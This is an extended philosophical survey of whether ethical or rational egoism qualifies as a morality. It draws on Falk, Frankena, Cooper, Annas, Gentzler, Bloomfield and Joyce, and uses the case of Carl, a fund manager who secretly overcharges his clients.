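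Falk's main example is a woman tied to a demanding parent. It could be sound advice to tell her that she ought to consider herself and break away now, hard as it may be on the parent. She shrinks from leaving, and the adviser tells her that she ought to do it above all else, which is more than giving her permission. This "ought" does not depend on her wishes and overrides another person's claims, yet it is based on her own good. Falk says that we lack adequate words for this, because it sounds strained either to call putting oneself first a moral commitment or to refuse flatly to call it one.

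Falk argues that duties to others are prominent because people care more readily about themselves than about others. If this were reversed, most of their burdensome duties would be to themselves, and morality would mainly protect individuals from their own social feelings. Nietzsche thought that this was already morality's real task.

None of these people is an egoist. The adviser knows that leaving will be hard on the parent and judges that the woman's own good matters more in this case. It is accepted early in the dialogue that one would "hardly be a human being" if other people's good could not count as a reason. Falk shows that a personal reason can bind as seriously as a social one and can sometimes override it. But his examples do not support the egoist's belief that personal reasons are the only ultimate reasons, or show that a life guided only by personal reasons is a morality.

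### Where Falk ends

Out could still argue that social duties have an extra authority because other people hold us to them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had suggested that "obligation", unlike "ought", properly applies only to such demands. Falk replies that other people are entitled to demand considerate treatment only because we ought to give it anyway. The prospect of blame may move someone who hesitates, but it adds nothing to the reasons he already had.

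He does think that social demands come earliest in each person's life. A child meets morality as a barrage of requests from parents, neighbors and God. These requests have authority and also protect the social order. Adults who judge for themselves may find that what has authority for them is not always what is useful to society. One may conclude that he ought to serve his community, and another that he ought to seek salvation in a Buddhist retreat.

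We can then keep the word "morality" for commitments that concern other people, but we have to admit that morality is no longer the final authority on what to do. Or we can use the word for whatever is the final authority, and admit that morality may not always serve society. Falk thinks current English favors the social meaning, but that each side has a case. He does not choose between them, and calls the issue "far more important to understand than to take sides on".

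The second option does not automatically make egoism a morality in Falk's sense. He means the commitments a person would have after honestly reviewing all the reasons. If a stranger's need is a reason to help, an egoist who ignores it has not done that review. But Falk also holds that a reason is something that would move a person who duly considered it. He allows that there could be someone whom other people's good would never move, though he finds the case incredible. On Falk's theory, a purely personal rule of life could take account of every reason that person has.

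### Frankena's two definitions

William Frankena drew the same division with two definitions in "The Concept of Morality" (1966). Under the formal definition, a person's principles are a morality if he takes them as prescriptive, gives them final authority over his conduct and, perhaps, universalizes them. The material definition adds a requirement of content. *Morality and Self-Government* (1981) quotes Frankena as saying that under a moral code, acts and agents are judged right or wrong, good or bad, "simply because of" their effect on the feelings, interests or ideals of other persons or sentient beings. The article also reports that he counted Hare, Falk, the existentialists and many religious thinkers among the formalists, and Baier, Stephen Toulmin and P. F. Strawson among their opponents. Falk fits awkwardly among the formalists because he declined to take sides.

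A rational egoist has a morality by the formal definition. She guides her conduct by a principle that nothing overrides, and she judges that everybody else ought to pursue their own interests too. If the definition includes universalizability, it excludes the free-riding egoist, who claims a permission that he denies to others.

Both egoists fail the material definition because of the word "simply". An egoist may condemn cruelty because cruel people lose their friends, but she will never condemn it simply because it hurts someone else. The definition allows a code to count effects on oneself as well as effects on others, so it leaves room for the alcoholic's duty to stop drinking, provided that this duty belongs to a code that also recognizes other people's claims.

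Some material definitions are less strict. McCarney's doctoral thesis *The Concept of Morality*, which has the same title as Frankena's paper, discusses G. J. Warnock's view that a moral judgment must at least profess to be about the good or harm of human beings. Taken literally, this would admit the egoist, since her own good is the good of a human being, so a definition meant to exclude her has to mention *other* people.

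### Why Frankena preferred the material definition

In the second edition of his textbook *Ethics* (1973), Frankena gave reasons for linking morality to other people. Like a language, he wrote, morality exists before the individual, who grows up into it, and it is largely social in its origins, sanctions and functions. He allowed that individuals could work out their own moral codes, but only if those codes embodied the moral point of view and the individuals believed that the rest of society should adopt at least the basic principles. He thought that considering only one's own desires or interests was not characteristic of that point of view. Using Freud's terms, he assigned prudence to the ego, which tries to satisfy the individual's desires as far as reality permits, and morality to the superego, which is not concerned only with satisfying them.

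He also asked what would happen if people took their moral problems to an egoist. If someone asks an egoist for moral advice, the egoist has to consider what he himself would gain from that person's action. If two people ask an egoist to judge their quarrel, he has to consider his own advantage. Frankena called such advice and judgment unsatisfactory and beside the point.

These cases show that egoists make untrustworthy advisers. But believing that B ought to do what is best for B is different from telling him so. Frankena considered a version of egoism in which people judge what others should do by what benefits those others, but he thought it inconsistent with the spirit of egoism unless judging that way benefited the person judging. That requirement is fair for the judgments egoists state aloud, but not for the ones they only believe.

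Frankena expected the egoist to object that she was preaching a new moral gospel, and that Frankena could not assume the old one without begging the question. He answered that living wholly by enlightened self-love "just is not a kind of morality". He called it nonmoral, and possibly immoral too, and took egoism to be a proposal to replace morality with something else.

Yet earlier in the same chapter Frankena had listed ethical egoism next to utilitarianism as a theory of what is morally right. He also allowed that perhaps we should all adopt the egoist's principle, "whether as a morality or as a substitute for morality", if there were compelling arguments for it. So although his definition gives egoism a different name, he still had to refute it. He had to examine the arguments for it, beginning with psychological egoism, as Falk's example of the lay analyst would lead one to expect.

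### Objections to both definitions

Frankena knew that definitions of this kind could be accused of begging the question. In a 1963 paper that McCarney quotes, he discussed Toulmin's view that the function of ethics is to harmonize people's aims. If Toulmin is right, Nietzsche had no morality, and the disagreement between the two was not a moral one. Frankena replied that anyone who calls some requirement essential to morality "will have his Nietzsche", since those who require universalizability also exclude people.

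An actual code of conduct raised the same problem. The philosopher John Ladd studied the Navaho and found their code purely prudential. He assumed it was a moral code and drew conclusions from it about morality in general. Frankena objected that we cannot say whether the Navaho have a morality until we have decided what a morality is, and that if their code lacks some feature, that may be a reason not to call it a morality. The objection is sound, so Ladd cannot use the Navaho code to show that morality may be prudential. But for the same reason, Frankena cannot show that morality must concern others by excluding the code.

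The formal definition has the opposite fault of admitting too much. A man might give final authority to the rule that nobody should walk on the lines of a pavement, and live by it. Critics say we could see this as a moral rule only against some background, such as a religious community that regarded walking on the lines as irreverent. This objection counts less against egoism, because nobody needs a special background to understand why a person would care how his own life goes.

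The material definition may also be too narrow. *On Frankena and Religious Ethics* (1975) criticizes Frankena's analysis for leaving central parts of Christian ethics outside morality. A defender could add more kinds of content, but each addition would look more like a view about what morality ought to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* grants that the line between a definition of morality and a moral theory is not entirely sharp. Regard for others could be part of what makes something a morality, or it could be a feature of every *correct* morality.

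### Cooper's social and autonomous moralities

In *Two Concepts of Morality* (1966), Neil Cooper drew a distinction, easily confused with Frankena's, between "positive" or "social" morality and "autonomous" or "individual" morality, and argued that both concepts are legitimate. A group's positive morality consists of customs that people cannot break without their neighbors reproaching them. A person makes an autonomous moral judgment when he stands back from those customs and makes up his own mind about them.

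This distinction concerns whose code it is, whereas Frankena's material condition concerns what the code is about. Someone might conclude on his own, though all his neighbors disagree, that he ought to devote his life to strangers. A village might reproach its members for neglecting their own health. Whether a code is social in Cooper's sense or autonomous therefore doesn't determine whether it requires regard for others.

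A lone egoist has no positive morality of her own, and in most societies her neighbors would reproach her for breaking theirs. But she has made up her own mind instead of following custom. Cooper thought it more rational to make autonomous judgments "critically", with reasons, than as immediate reactions, and the egoist can always give the reason that an act serves her interests. McCarney complains that Cooper never explains how a person's autonomous *moral* judgments differ from the other judgments he makes for himself. Without that explanation, we cannot tell whether the egoist's autonomous policy is a morality.

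Cooper did offer a partial test. He held that the purpose of moral language is to reach agreement about what to do, so anyone who sincerely calls another person's proposed act wrong must want that person to avoid it. Ann, the egoist who wants the last seat at the hockey game, would fail this test because she thinks Bob would be wrong to stay at home but hopes he will. McCarney rejects the test because someone may sincerely judge an act wrong without caring what others think or do. That seems right about someone who has given up hope of influencing anybody. Ann is a harder case, since she wants Bob to do what she judges wrong.

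## Whether aiming at one's own good life is selfish, and whether selfishness achieves it

Suppose Carl manages the savings of several hundred retired people and overcharges each of them by a few dollars a month. Nobody ever notices. Carl retires rich, stays cheerful and healthy, and dies in his sleep at ninety. If he lived by the rule of serving himself, he had a morality under Frankena's formal definition but not under the material one, and neither definition settles whether he made a mistake.

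Eudaimonists, who start from the agent's own good life, usually say that Carl did, because he failed to live well. One objection is that people who are honest in order to live well are as self-centered as Carl. Another is that he seems to have lived very well.

### Egoism in form

Bernard Williams called the outlook of Plato and Aristotle "formally egoistic" because they thought they had to show each person that he had good reason to live ethically, and that the reason had to concern what he himself would be if he had an ethical character. Williams says they tried "to give an account of the self into which that life fits". They did not start from satisfactions that anyone might want, such as money and pleasure, and argue that ethical people get more of them. He considered the crudest religious teaching, on which God rewards the just and punishes the unjust, more egoistic than this. Such a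 reward would appeal to Carl as he is, whereas Plato and Aristotle would tell him that he had misunderstood what was good for him.

Williams found the person Aristotle admires "disquietingly concerned with himself". For example, Aristotle contrasts truthfulness with boasting and false modesty, where one would expect him to contrast it with being unreliable about the truth.

Julia Annas defends the Greek approach in "Virtue Ethics and the Charge of Egoism", her chapter of Bloomfield's 2008 volume. Her main opponent is Thomas Hurka, who argued in *Virtue, Vice and Value* (2001) that such theories are "foundationally egoistic". According to Hurka, they imply that a person has reason to act rightly only, or ultimately, because doing so contributes to her own flourishing. If she believes this and acts on it, her main motive will be a desire for her own flourishing, and that is not how a virtuous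 person thinks. If the theory instead required her not to think about her flourishing, it would be what Derek Parfit called self-effacing, because it would require people not to be guided by it.

Suppose Ruth, an honest manager in Carl's line of business, finds that a clerical error has cost a widow fifty dollars, and sends the money back. Annas would say that if Ruth was thinking of her own flourishing when she did this, she was not acting from fairness. A fair person thinks about what the widow is owed. If flourishing consists in living virtuously, then aiming at flourishing is the same as aiming to be fair, generous and brave. Ruth is trying to live her own life well and not the widow's, but this is because her own life is the only one she can live.

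Annas agrees that virtuous people tend to stop thinking about flourishing when they deliberate, but she thinks this is harmless. A beginner at the piano thinks about how to play well, while an expert responds to the music but can recover those thoughts when she teaches. Similarly, a child may need to hear why fairness is part of a good life, while Ruth no longer thinks about it but could explain it to the child. Annas contrasts this with consequentialists who advise people to forget their theory most of the time because doing so produces better results. R. M. Hare described such a person as containing an "archangel", who knows the theory, and a "prole", whom the archangel manages. The two cannot reason together, whereas Ruth's explanation to the child does not conflict with her reason for repaying the widow.

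This defense works only if flourishing consists at least partly in virtue, so it does not cover every theory that starts from the agent's final end. Annas concedes that Epicurus probably was an egoist, because he took flourishing to be a pleasant state of oneself, which one can pursue at other people's expense.

### Virtue as a benefit to the virtuous

Shaver thinks the usual defenses of Plato and Aristotle fail. Defenders say that virtue is not a means to some further benefit, and that a person's happiness consists in doing things like helping others for their sake. Shaver accepts both points for the sake of argument, but replies that neither shows that Plato or Aristotle recognized any ultimate reason for acting besides benefit to the agent. They still seem to recommend virtue because it is a benefit.

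Annas's account does not answer Hurka's charge in this form, because it describes what Ruth thinks about but does not explain why the widow's loss is a reason for her to act. A eudaimonist might say that the loss is a reason because responding to it is part of Ruth's living well. Then Ruth's good is the source of the reason, however little she thinks about it, and the theory is a form of rational egoism. Or the eudaimonist might say that the loss is a reason in itself, and that living well includes responding to such reasons. This view is not egoism, but it no longer uses Ruth's flourishing to explain the reasons for being fair.

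Annas would probably refuse to choose. She complains that Hurka expects, without argument, an ethical theory to derive everything from one basic good that can be defined without mentioning the virtues. She is entitled to reject that expectation, but the question about the widow does not depend on it. One can ask what makes the widow's loss a reason without expecting the same answer to cover every other reason.

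Shaver mentions a suggestion by Joyce Jenkins that would avoid the difficulty. Perhaps Plato and Aristotle thought that a person who helps someone has two ultimate reasons, to benefit herself and to benefit the other, which are separate but always coincide. If so, neither was a rational egoist, since a rational egoist recognizes only the first reason. But they would need to explain why the two reasons always coincide.

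### Gentzler's complex egoist

Gentzler, in *How Should I Be?*, accepts that Plato was a rational egoist and denies that this is a fault. Philosophers usually attack what she calls Simple-Minded Rational Egoism, the view that only self-interest carries independent weight in a rational person's decisions. She argues that Plato cannot have believed this, because the philosophers in his ideal city would much rather study than govern, but Socrates says they will take their turns at governing because the demand is just and they are just people. They do not calculate what they will gain. Yet Socrates also tries to prove that just people are happier, as if justice would otherwise be irrational.

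Gentzler reconciles these passages by arguing that people do better for themselves if they often act without considering their own interests. Hunger makes us eat without working out whether eating is the best use of our time. Someone who retaliated only when it benefited him would be an easy victim for enemies who made sure it didn't, so a hot temper can protect him. Families need trust, and a husband or child will notice if a woman's devotion depends on what she gets in return. Gentzler thinks people should use reason to decide which motives to cultivate, and then usually let those motives operate without supervision. On this account, a consideration is an ultimate reason for someone if she will most reliably achieve happiness by giving it independent weight.

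This separates the question of what Ruth's ultimate reasons are from the question of what makes them reasons. Her ultimate reasons may include justice, her children's needs and the creation of beauty as well as her own welfare. They are all reasons because she will be happier if she treats them as reasons. Plato's egoism, as Gentzler interprets it, answers only the second question. Gentzler thinks it explains why people firmly committed to justice still want to be told that justice is good for them.

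Gentzler's theory describes ordinary motives far better than the simple version does, but it makes other people's claims on us depend on circumstances. Gentzler says that a mother would have to be crazy to keep to the demanding norms of family life in a household where everyone else fought for their own interests. Similarly, the losses of Carl's clients gave him a reason only if caring about them would most reliably have made him happier. Gentzler can reply that Carl was lucky, and that a habit of cheating when nobody is looking is dangerous because most people are poor judges of when nobody is looking. This is good advice for most people, but if Carl was an excellent judge of the risk and would have gained nothing by caring about his clients, then on this theory their losses gave him no reason to charge them correctly. Ewing's objection that hurting other people is wrong whether or not it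 also hurts oneself applies here too, although Gentzler's egoist may feel for other people as warmly as anyone.

### Bloomfield's argument from self-respect

Annas's and Gentzler's arguments both depend on Carl missing something. Paul Bloomfield tries to say what it is in "Why It's Bad to Be Bad", his chapter of the 2008 volume. He allows that a selfish person's view can be a moral theory, so he has to show that it is a bad one. He considers the case most favorable to the selfish person, in which that person gets away with everything, and asks whether the selfish person has still harmed himself.

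Bloomfield (2015), in *Good to Be Bad?*, recommends starting with the question "Why not be immoral?" instead of "Why be moral?", because so many people think that morality is opposed to their happiness. He wants an answer that begins from premises an egoist already accepts. Proving that the egoist is irrational would not be enough, since the egoist may care no more about rationality than about morality. But the egoist does care about being happy, and he would probably agree that a happy person needs self-respect. Bloomfield (2016), in *Morality is necessary for happiness*, argues that morality is necessary for happiness because it is necessary for self-respect, and self-respect is necessary for happiness.

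The first premise needs the most support. Applied to Carl, the argument of the 2008 chapter runs roughly as follows:

1. Carl and his clients are who they are partly because of properties they share, such as being human.
2. In cheating his clients, Carl disrespects them, because he does not regard their being human as a sufficient reason to leave their money alone.
3. If one person disrespects another, and they share properties that make each of them who they are, then the first also disrespects himself.
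4. So Carl disrespects himself and, to that extent, lacks self-respect.
5. Nobody can be happy without self-respect, so Carl is not happy.

Carl might object that he respects himself a great deal. Bloomfield answers that this self-respect is fraudulent whether or not Carl thinks he deserves better treatment than his clients. If he does think so, he needs to say why. "Because I am me" is not an adequate reason, since everybody can say it. "Because I am clever" is little better, since Carl could lose his cleverness through illness or old age, and he would hardly agree that people might then treat him as he treats his clients. Bloomfield concludes that Carl is deceiving himself, because he believes in his own superiority against the evidence and only because he wants to. If Carl instead admits that his clients deserve as much respect as he does, he has to keep this belief from affecting how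 he treats them.

Bloomfield developed the argument in *The Virtues of Happiness* (2014). The book relies on a distinction between "appraisal respect", which people earn by their achievements or character, and "recognition respect", which is due to them simply as people. Carl may have plenty of appraisal respect for himself, since deceiving several hundred clients for decades takes skill. But Bloomfield argues that achievements matter only if the life they belong to already has value, so appraisal respect depends on recognition respect.

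Matt Stichter (2015), reviewing *The Virtues of Happiness*, singles out Bloomfield's example of Craig Cobb, a white supremacist who discovered late in life that he was partly of African descent. In despising black people, Cobb had unknowingly despised himself, which shows that someone can disrespect himself without feeling it. But the example is unusually favorable to step 3, because Cobb despised people *for* a feature that he turned out to have. Carl is indifferent to his clients' interests but doesn't despise them for being human, so it is less clear that his indifference commits him to any attitude toward his own humanity.

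Carl can also escape the dilemma by believing only that his own happiness gives him reasons and that his clients' happiness gives them reasons, so that each of them would be right to cheat him if they could do so safely. He need not believe that he deserves more than they do, or that he deserves anything. Sidgwick's careful egoist holds this position, and it involves no false belief in his own superiority. Bloomfield suspects that anyone who talks like this is being disingenuous and would be indignant if somebody cheated him. Many people would be indignant, but a consistent egoist could be merely annoyed, without thinking he had been wronged.

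If Carl takes this position, he does seem to lack recognition respect for himself, since he does not think that his being human gives other people any reason to treat him well. Bloomfield would say that Carl has given up something he needs to be happy. The dispute is then about whether Carl needs this respect or only needs to care about himself.

Neera Badhwar, in another review of *The Virtues of Happiness*, raises a different difficulty. People have often respected members of their own community while denying that foreigners, women, or followers of other religions had the qualities that deserve respect. They were badly wrong, but Badhwar thinks they had some genuine self-respect, because they recognized some people as ends in themselves. Bloomfield also argues that people cannot know themselves without knowing other human beings, and so cannot recognize their own worth if they fail to recognize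 the worth of others. Badhwar finds this argument better, but replies that someone who looks down only on outsiders can still learn much about human beings from his neighbors. If Carl is devoted to his family and his friends at the golf club, and cheats only strangers, he may have most of the self-respect that other people have.

### Joyce's reply

Richard Joyce answered the 2008 argument in "Morality, Schmorality", a chapter in the same volume. He grants that a person who uses everyone as a tool, and has no real friends, is very probably damaging himself, but he doubts that many such people exist. Most wrongdoers treat some people as friends and others as potential victims. A Mafia hit man, for example, may kill out of loyalty to the head of the family, or even love for him.

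Bloomfield said that the harm comes in degrees, so someone who is slightly immoral damages his self-respect slightly. Joyce thinks this does not follow, because the harm may come from the immorality being extreme. A man who is dishonest on his tax return or needlessly rude to a taxi driver may keep some of his beliefs apart from others, but everybody does this a little, and only extreme cases seem to be harmful. If he was rude to the driver, he may have lost the chance of a friendship, but even saints have to pass up most of the friendships they might have had. A total absence of love would ruin a life, but it does not follow that a small wrong to a stranger makes a life slightly worse.

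Ralph Wedgwood makes a similar point about Joseph Butler in his chapter of the volume. Butler tried to show that vice makes people miserable, but his examples were extravagant vices such as intemperance and excessive ambition. Wedgwood observes that a much more common vice is callousness toward people too far away to retaliate, including the poor in distant countries and future generations. It is hard to see what pleasures this costs anyone, and it spares the callous person the anxiety that a better one would feel. Carl's vice is closer to this than to the vices Butler described. (Wedgwood still thinks that people ought to live virtuously, and that they have to accept the cost.)

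Joyce's other objection applies even to a thoroughly selfish Carl. If Bloomfield has proved that Carl deceives himself about his own worth, he has found a fault in Carl's thinking, but he has not shown that this fault harms Carl. Self-deception often does harm people, as when a man ignores the symptoms of a disease, but those cases are obvious. If philosophers have needed more than two thousand years to detect Carl's self-deception, and many still deny that it exists, nobody can assume that it has the usual bad effects.

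At the end of his chapter, Bloomfield lists some things that Carl would lack, including the satisfaction of living one's life well, the joy of loving someone for that person's own sake, and the peace of mind of having nothing to hide. Joyce replies that getting away with something is also satisfying, and that some people who have experienced both satisfactions probably prefer that one. He also doesn't remember feeling any joy in seeing things as they are when he last considered that one plus one equals two. He doesn't deny that honest people often enjoy their honesty. But Bloomfield needs this joy to be available to everyone in all circumstances, and never outweighed by the gains from cheating.

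Joyce's replies show that self-deception and occasional cheating are not enough to prove that Carl was unhappy, but they do not show that he was happy. Bloomfield accepts that a few small wrongs will not ruin a life. He could point out that Carl's were neither few nor small, since he cheated hundreds of people every month for decades. That makes Carl a worse man than the one who was rude to the taxi driver, but if Joyce is right, Carl's life was not necessarily worse for him.

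### The paradox of happiness

Selfishness might also defeat itself because people who do everything for the sake of their own happiness tend to be less happy than people who care about other things. Sidgwick thought this happens because we fully enjoy our work and friendships only when we are absorbed in them, and checking how happy they make us distracts us. According to Badhwar, Bloomfield thinks this explanation is too shallow, because an egoist could stop checking and still regard his friends as mere means. Bloomfield thinks the real trouble is the egoist's belief that his own happiness is the most valuable thing in the world and that nothing else has value apart from it, which prevents him from having the friendships that would make him happy.

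Stichter suggests a solution for the egoist. In 1984 Peter Railton described a sophisticated hedonist, who aims to have the happiest life he can but does not decide what to do by calculating his pleasures. He may do things for their own sake or for the sake of other people. He is still a hedonist because he would act differently if acting this way kept him from the happiest life. On Gentzler's reading, Plato gives much the same advice.

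A sophisticated Carl can love his wife for her own sake and help his friends without weighing what he gives up, provided that he would change his ways if this made him miserable in the long run. He then gets the benefits of real friendship. The paradox gives him a reason to care about some people, but not about his clients, from whom he wants only money. Stichter wonders whether anyone could keep living this way. Carl might slip back into calculating, or he might come to care about his friends so much that he would stand by them even if it made him unhappy. In the second case he would no longer be an egoist, and would perhaps be happier, but his clients would be no better off.

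Badhwar questions the other half of Bloomfield's position, his advice that we should pursue valuable things only because they are valuable and not because they make us happy. She imagines someone who loves both mathematics and philosophy and chooses to teach mathematics partly because it pays better. This person values mathematics both for its own sake and as a means to happiness, and nothing seems wrong with that. Bloomfield even calls happiness a by-product of living virtuously. Badhwar points out that this fits badly with his main argument, that we should be virtuous because we cannot be happy otherwise.

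### What Carl could be missing

Whether Carl's life went badly depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, Bloomfield has little support for saying that it did, since he allows that a person may not feel the loss of self-respect. He would have to show that cheats have less pleasure over a lifetime than they would have had as honest people. This may be true of many cheats, who worry about discovery or lose their friends. But the description of Carl rules out those troubles, and the claim that nobody could be like him needs evidence. Williams also wondered whether such people exist. He described horrible people who seem to be flourishing by the standard of "the bright eye and the gleaming coat", but added that they might be mostly a projection of ours, more plausible in the past than in the present.

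If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, whether Carl's life goes well depends on what he wants. Bloomfield compares immorality to cheating in a contest and says that the victory is hollow. Stichter replies that it is hollow for an athlete who wants to be the best, since cheating shows that he probably is not, but not for someone who only wants the winner's rewards. Such a person might even enter a different contest, to be the best at deceiving people, and win that one fairly. So if Carl wants to *deserve* respect, his life has failed in a way he does not know about. If he wants only a big house and his neighbors' good opinion, he got what he wanted.

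One might say that Carl would want something better if he were in a better condition to judge. Williams suggests that a change can be in someone's real interests, although he does not think so, if it meets two conditions. He must be glad of the change afterward, but someone brainwashed by a sect may be glad of that too, so the change must also remove a general incapacity that explains why he could not see his interests before. A suicidal teenager who cannot believe that anything will improve has such an incapacity. If Carl were incapable of affection, he might have one too, and we could reasonably say that a cure would have been good for him. But it is difficult to find a general incapacity in a man who loves his family, understands other people well and does not mind robbing them.

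An objective theory of welfare serves Bloomfield better. If self-respect based on a true view of oneself is an objective good, then Carl's life lacked one such good, and his contentment alone does not make up for it. Even so, Bloomfield has to show that no life without this good can go well. Carl had health, money, long friendships and interesting work. Someone who accepts a list of objective goods may well conclude that a life with nearly all of them was a good life with a serious flaw.

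Annas can reach a firmer conclusion, because she thinks that virtue is necessary for flourishing and that wealth is no evidence of flourishing. She discusses a test in which Brad Hooker imagines two people with equally wretched lives: Upright, who was virtuous, and Unscrupulous, who was not. Hooker thinks we would obviously not feel sorrier for Unscrupulous, which suggests that Unscrupulous did not miss a benefit by lacking virtue. Annas objects that the answer depends on who "we" are. Upright people will judge the case differently from unscrupulous ones, and she doubts that anyone could judge it neutrally. She thinks the same happens in ordinary life, when people disagree about whether a man who lost everything by doing the right thing ruined his life or deserves admiration.

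That is a fair description of such disagreements, so Carl's wealth is no objection to Annas's view. But it also means she cannot show Carl that he failed by his own standards, as Bloomfield hoped to do. Carl can reject any theory of welfare on which his life must have gone badly, and the theories he is likely to accept allow that it may have gone well. An objection like Ewing's, that the losses of Carl's clients were a reason not to overcharge them, avoids this problem because it could be true however well Carl's life went.

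## The claim that a selfish person has a morality, and the objections to it, since 2008

Bloomfield thinks Carl had a morality, though a bad one. One can accept this claim without accepting his argument that cheats lack self-respect, and vice versa. He made the claim briefly in the introduction to his 2008 volume, argued for it in a 2013 article against moral error theory, and defended the definition behind it in a 2019 encyclopedia article.

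The definition is Frankena's formal one without the universalizability requirement, so a person's morality is his rule of life. Bloomfield adds that a person who fails to live up to his rule, through weakness or neglect, still has it. To find out whether Carl had a morality, we would ask what settled his hardest choices. If his own advantage always settled them, and he thought he ought to live that way, then pursuing his own advantage was his morality.

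### Vicious moralities

Bloomfield supports the definition by observing that people describe those with bad moral values as still having moral values. Taliban morality permits the stoning of adulteresses, he says, and Dick Cheney's morality permits the torture of suspected terrorists. He says that even Hitler had a moral view of the world, however depraved. For Bloomfield, vicious moralities are still moralities "in the way that bad reasons are still reasons", because they express the values by which someone strives to live. He treats psychopaths as a limiting case, if they are insane and so not responsible for what they do.

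The comparison with reasons illustrates this view but does little to support it. A bad argument is still an argument, but a counterfeit banknote is not a banknote, so we cannot assume that a vicious morality is a morality. We call something a bad reason when somebody treated it as a reason, as when a manager rejects an applicant because of her accent. Similarly, a bad morality would be a set of values that somebody treated as a morality. A defender of the social conception can accept this and say that Carl treated his rule only as a plan for getting rich. Bloomfield would have to answer that giving a rule final authority over one's life amounts to treating it as a morality, which is the point in dispute.

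The examples are also weak because none of them is a case of egoism. The Taliban believe they are enforcing God's law, defenders of torture usually say that it protects innocent people, and Hitler demanded sacrifices for the supposed good of a race. Each of these codes tells people to put something ahead of their own interests. The examples show that a morality can be cruel and can disregard most of humanity, but they do not support the further claim that someone who cares about nobody else has moral values too. Bloomfield finds that claim "perfectly reasonable", and perhaps it is.

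He comes closer with a decision that Herbert Freeman Jr. faced after Hurricane Katrina. Freeman had brought his elderly mother to the Superdome in New Orleans, where she died. Days later, armed National Guardsmen ordered him onto a bus and would not let him see her first. He prayed and got on. Bloomfield lists what Freeman had to consider, including his safety and self-respect, his duty to his mother, the other evacuees, and whether the order was an abuse of power. He argues that these were all moral considerations and that it would be invidious to call only some of them moral.

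This argument is persuasive about Freeman. It shows that a person's own interests can count in a moral decision alongside other people's. But Carl considered only his own interests, and Freeman's safety may have been a moral consideration partly because he was weighing it against the claims of others.

### Whether a definition should be neutral

Bloomfield also argues that a definition of morality should not settle which morality is right. He says the meaning of "moral" may rule out a frog's point of view, but we should not use it to establish substantial claims about what people owe one another. On the formal definition, Gandhi and Hitler each had a moral point of view, and we then have to argue about which was better. If a definition includes a normative principle, theories that lack the principle "do not even enter into the running" as possible moral truths. Bloomfield thinks this gives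 the formal definition an advantage, though not a decisive one.

Whether a requirement of content begs the question depends on what else is in the definition. If "morality" just means a code that gives weight to other people's interests, Carl can agree that he has no morality without accepting any conclusion about how to live, just as he could agree that he has no religion. But if the definition adds that this code has final authority over everyone's conduct, then saying that morality exists implies that Carl ought to give weight to his clients' interests. A philosopher who takes the existence of morality in this sense for granted has assumed what Carl denies.

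Bloomfield describes the social conception in this second way, since he says morality has final authority on both conceptions. His complaint is fair against philosophers who define morality by both its content and its authority. It does not apply to those who follow one of Falk's suggestions and use the word "morality" only for commitments to other people, while accepting that something else may have final authority.

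### From rational egoism to ethical egoism

The argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, from rational egoism back to ethical egoism, would also make egoism a moral theory, whatever anyone's rule of life is. It needs a premise that connects the plain "ought" with the moral one:

1. I ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes my self-interest.
2. I morally ought to do an act if and only if I ought to do it, and for the same reasons.
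3. So I morally ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes my self-interest.

Step 1 is rational egoism and step 3 is ethical egoism. The argument is valid, but step 2 is stronger than it may appear. Philosophers who say morality must tell us what we have most reason to do often mean only that we should never break a moral requirement for nonmoral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common view. This view is half of step 2: if I morally ought to do something, I ought to do it.

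If we combine that half with rational egoism, it follows that morality never requires me to act against my interests, but not that it requires whatever serves them. Perhaps morality requires only acts of fairness that happen to serve my interests, such as repaying a friend who will lend to me again, while buying myself a better mattress is merely sensible. Perhaps there are no moral requirements at all. To get to ethical egoism, we also need the other half of step 2, that whatever I ought to do I *morally* ought to do. Philosophers with the Socratic conception accept this, but those with the social conception do not, so the argument will not persuade them.

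Some philosophers reject even the more common half. Bernard Gert held that it is always rationally permissible to act morally but not always rationally required. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, asks why a person should follow morality rather than prudence or his own preferences, and argues against the usual answer, that morality has a privileged relation to practical rationality. Portmore, reviewing Dorsey's 2016 book *The Limits of Moral Authority*, explains Dorsey's view that someone can fail to do what morality requires without failing to do what he ought to do, all things considered. If Dorsey is right, a rational egoist can say that morality demands sacrifices that she ought not to make, but egoism would then not be her moral theory.

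One can also run the argument in reverse. Suppose we are sure that Carl morally ought to have charged his clients correctly, even though he lost money by it. If we also think that people ought to do what they morally ought to do, we can conclude that rational egoism is false. Egoism could still be somebody's moral theory, because anyone who *believes* steps 1 and 2 is committed to step 3, and so to a moral theory, even if step 1 is mistaken.

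### The free rider and the fund

Bloomfield drops universalizability because it would exclude the free-riding egoist, whom he calls an "ethical solipsist".

Suppose that ten people may each pay 10 into a fund. Somebody triples the money and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they paid. Each payment of 10 becomes 30, so the person who makes it gets back 3 and loses 7, while the other nine people gain 3 each. My net gain depends on how many of the others pay:

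| Others who pay | My gain if I pay | My gain if I do not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 27 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 0 | −7 | 0 |

I always get 7 more if I keep my money. But if everyone keeps their money, everyone gets 0, when they could each have had 20.

An ordinary ethical egoist says each of the ten ought to keep their money. This judgment is universalizable, though the result is bad for all of them. The free-riding egoist says *he* ought to keep his money and the other nine ought to pay. If they all do as he thinks they should, he gets 27 and they get 17 each. He cannot extend his permission to the others, because if they used it there would be no fund to exploit. Bloomfield calls the position despicable but says the free rider clearly has a rule of life. For that reason, Bloomfield does not regard universalizability as neutral.

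This person is easy to confuse with an ordinary egoist who keeps quiet. Bloomfield says that the free rider does not think everyone else ought to maximize their own interests, and explains this partly by saying that the free rider would prefer other people to be fair and altruistic because that makes them easier to exploit. But an ordinary egoist has the same preference. She would rather have 27 than 0, so she hopes the others will pay even though she believes they ought not to. Like Ann with her hockey seat, she passes the universalizability test.

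The free rider fails the test only if he judges that the others really ought to pay, although paying costs each of them 7. He may think that they ought to pay because he gains 3 from each of them, or he may accept ordinary morality for everyone except himself. Both attitudes seem possible, but they are stranger than ordinary selfishness, and free riders of this kind are probably rarer than Bloomfield's description suggests.

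In 2013, Bloomfield dropped universalizability on the ground that the Socratic conception would count a free rider as having a morality. This will not persuade anyone who doubts the Socratic conception. A better reason is that universalizability concerns a person's judgments about other people, whereas a rule of life guides his own conduct. The free rider could live by his rule for fifty years, and reproach himself whenever he carelessly missed a chance to free ride, whatever he thought other people ought to do.

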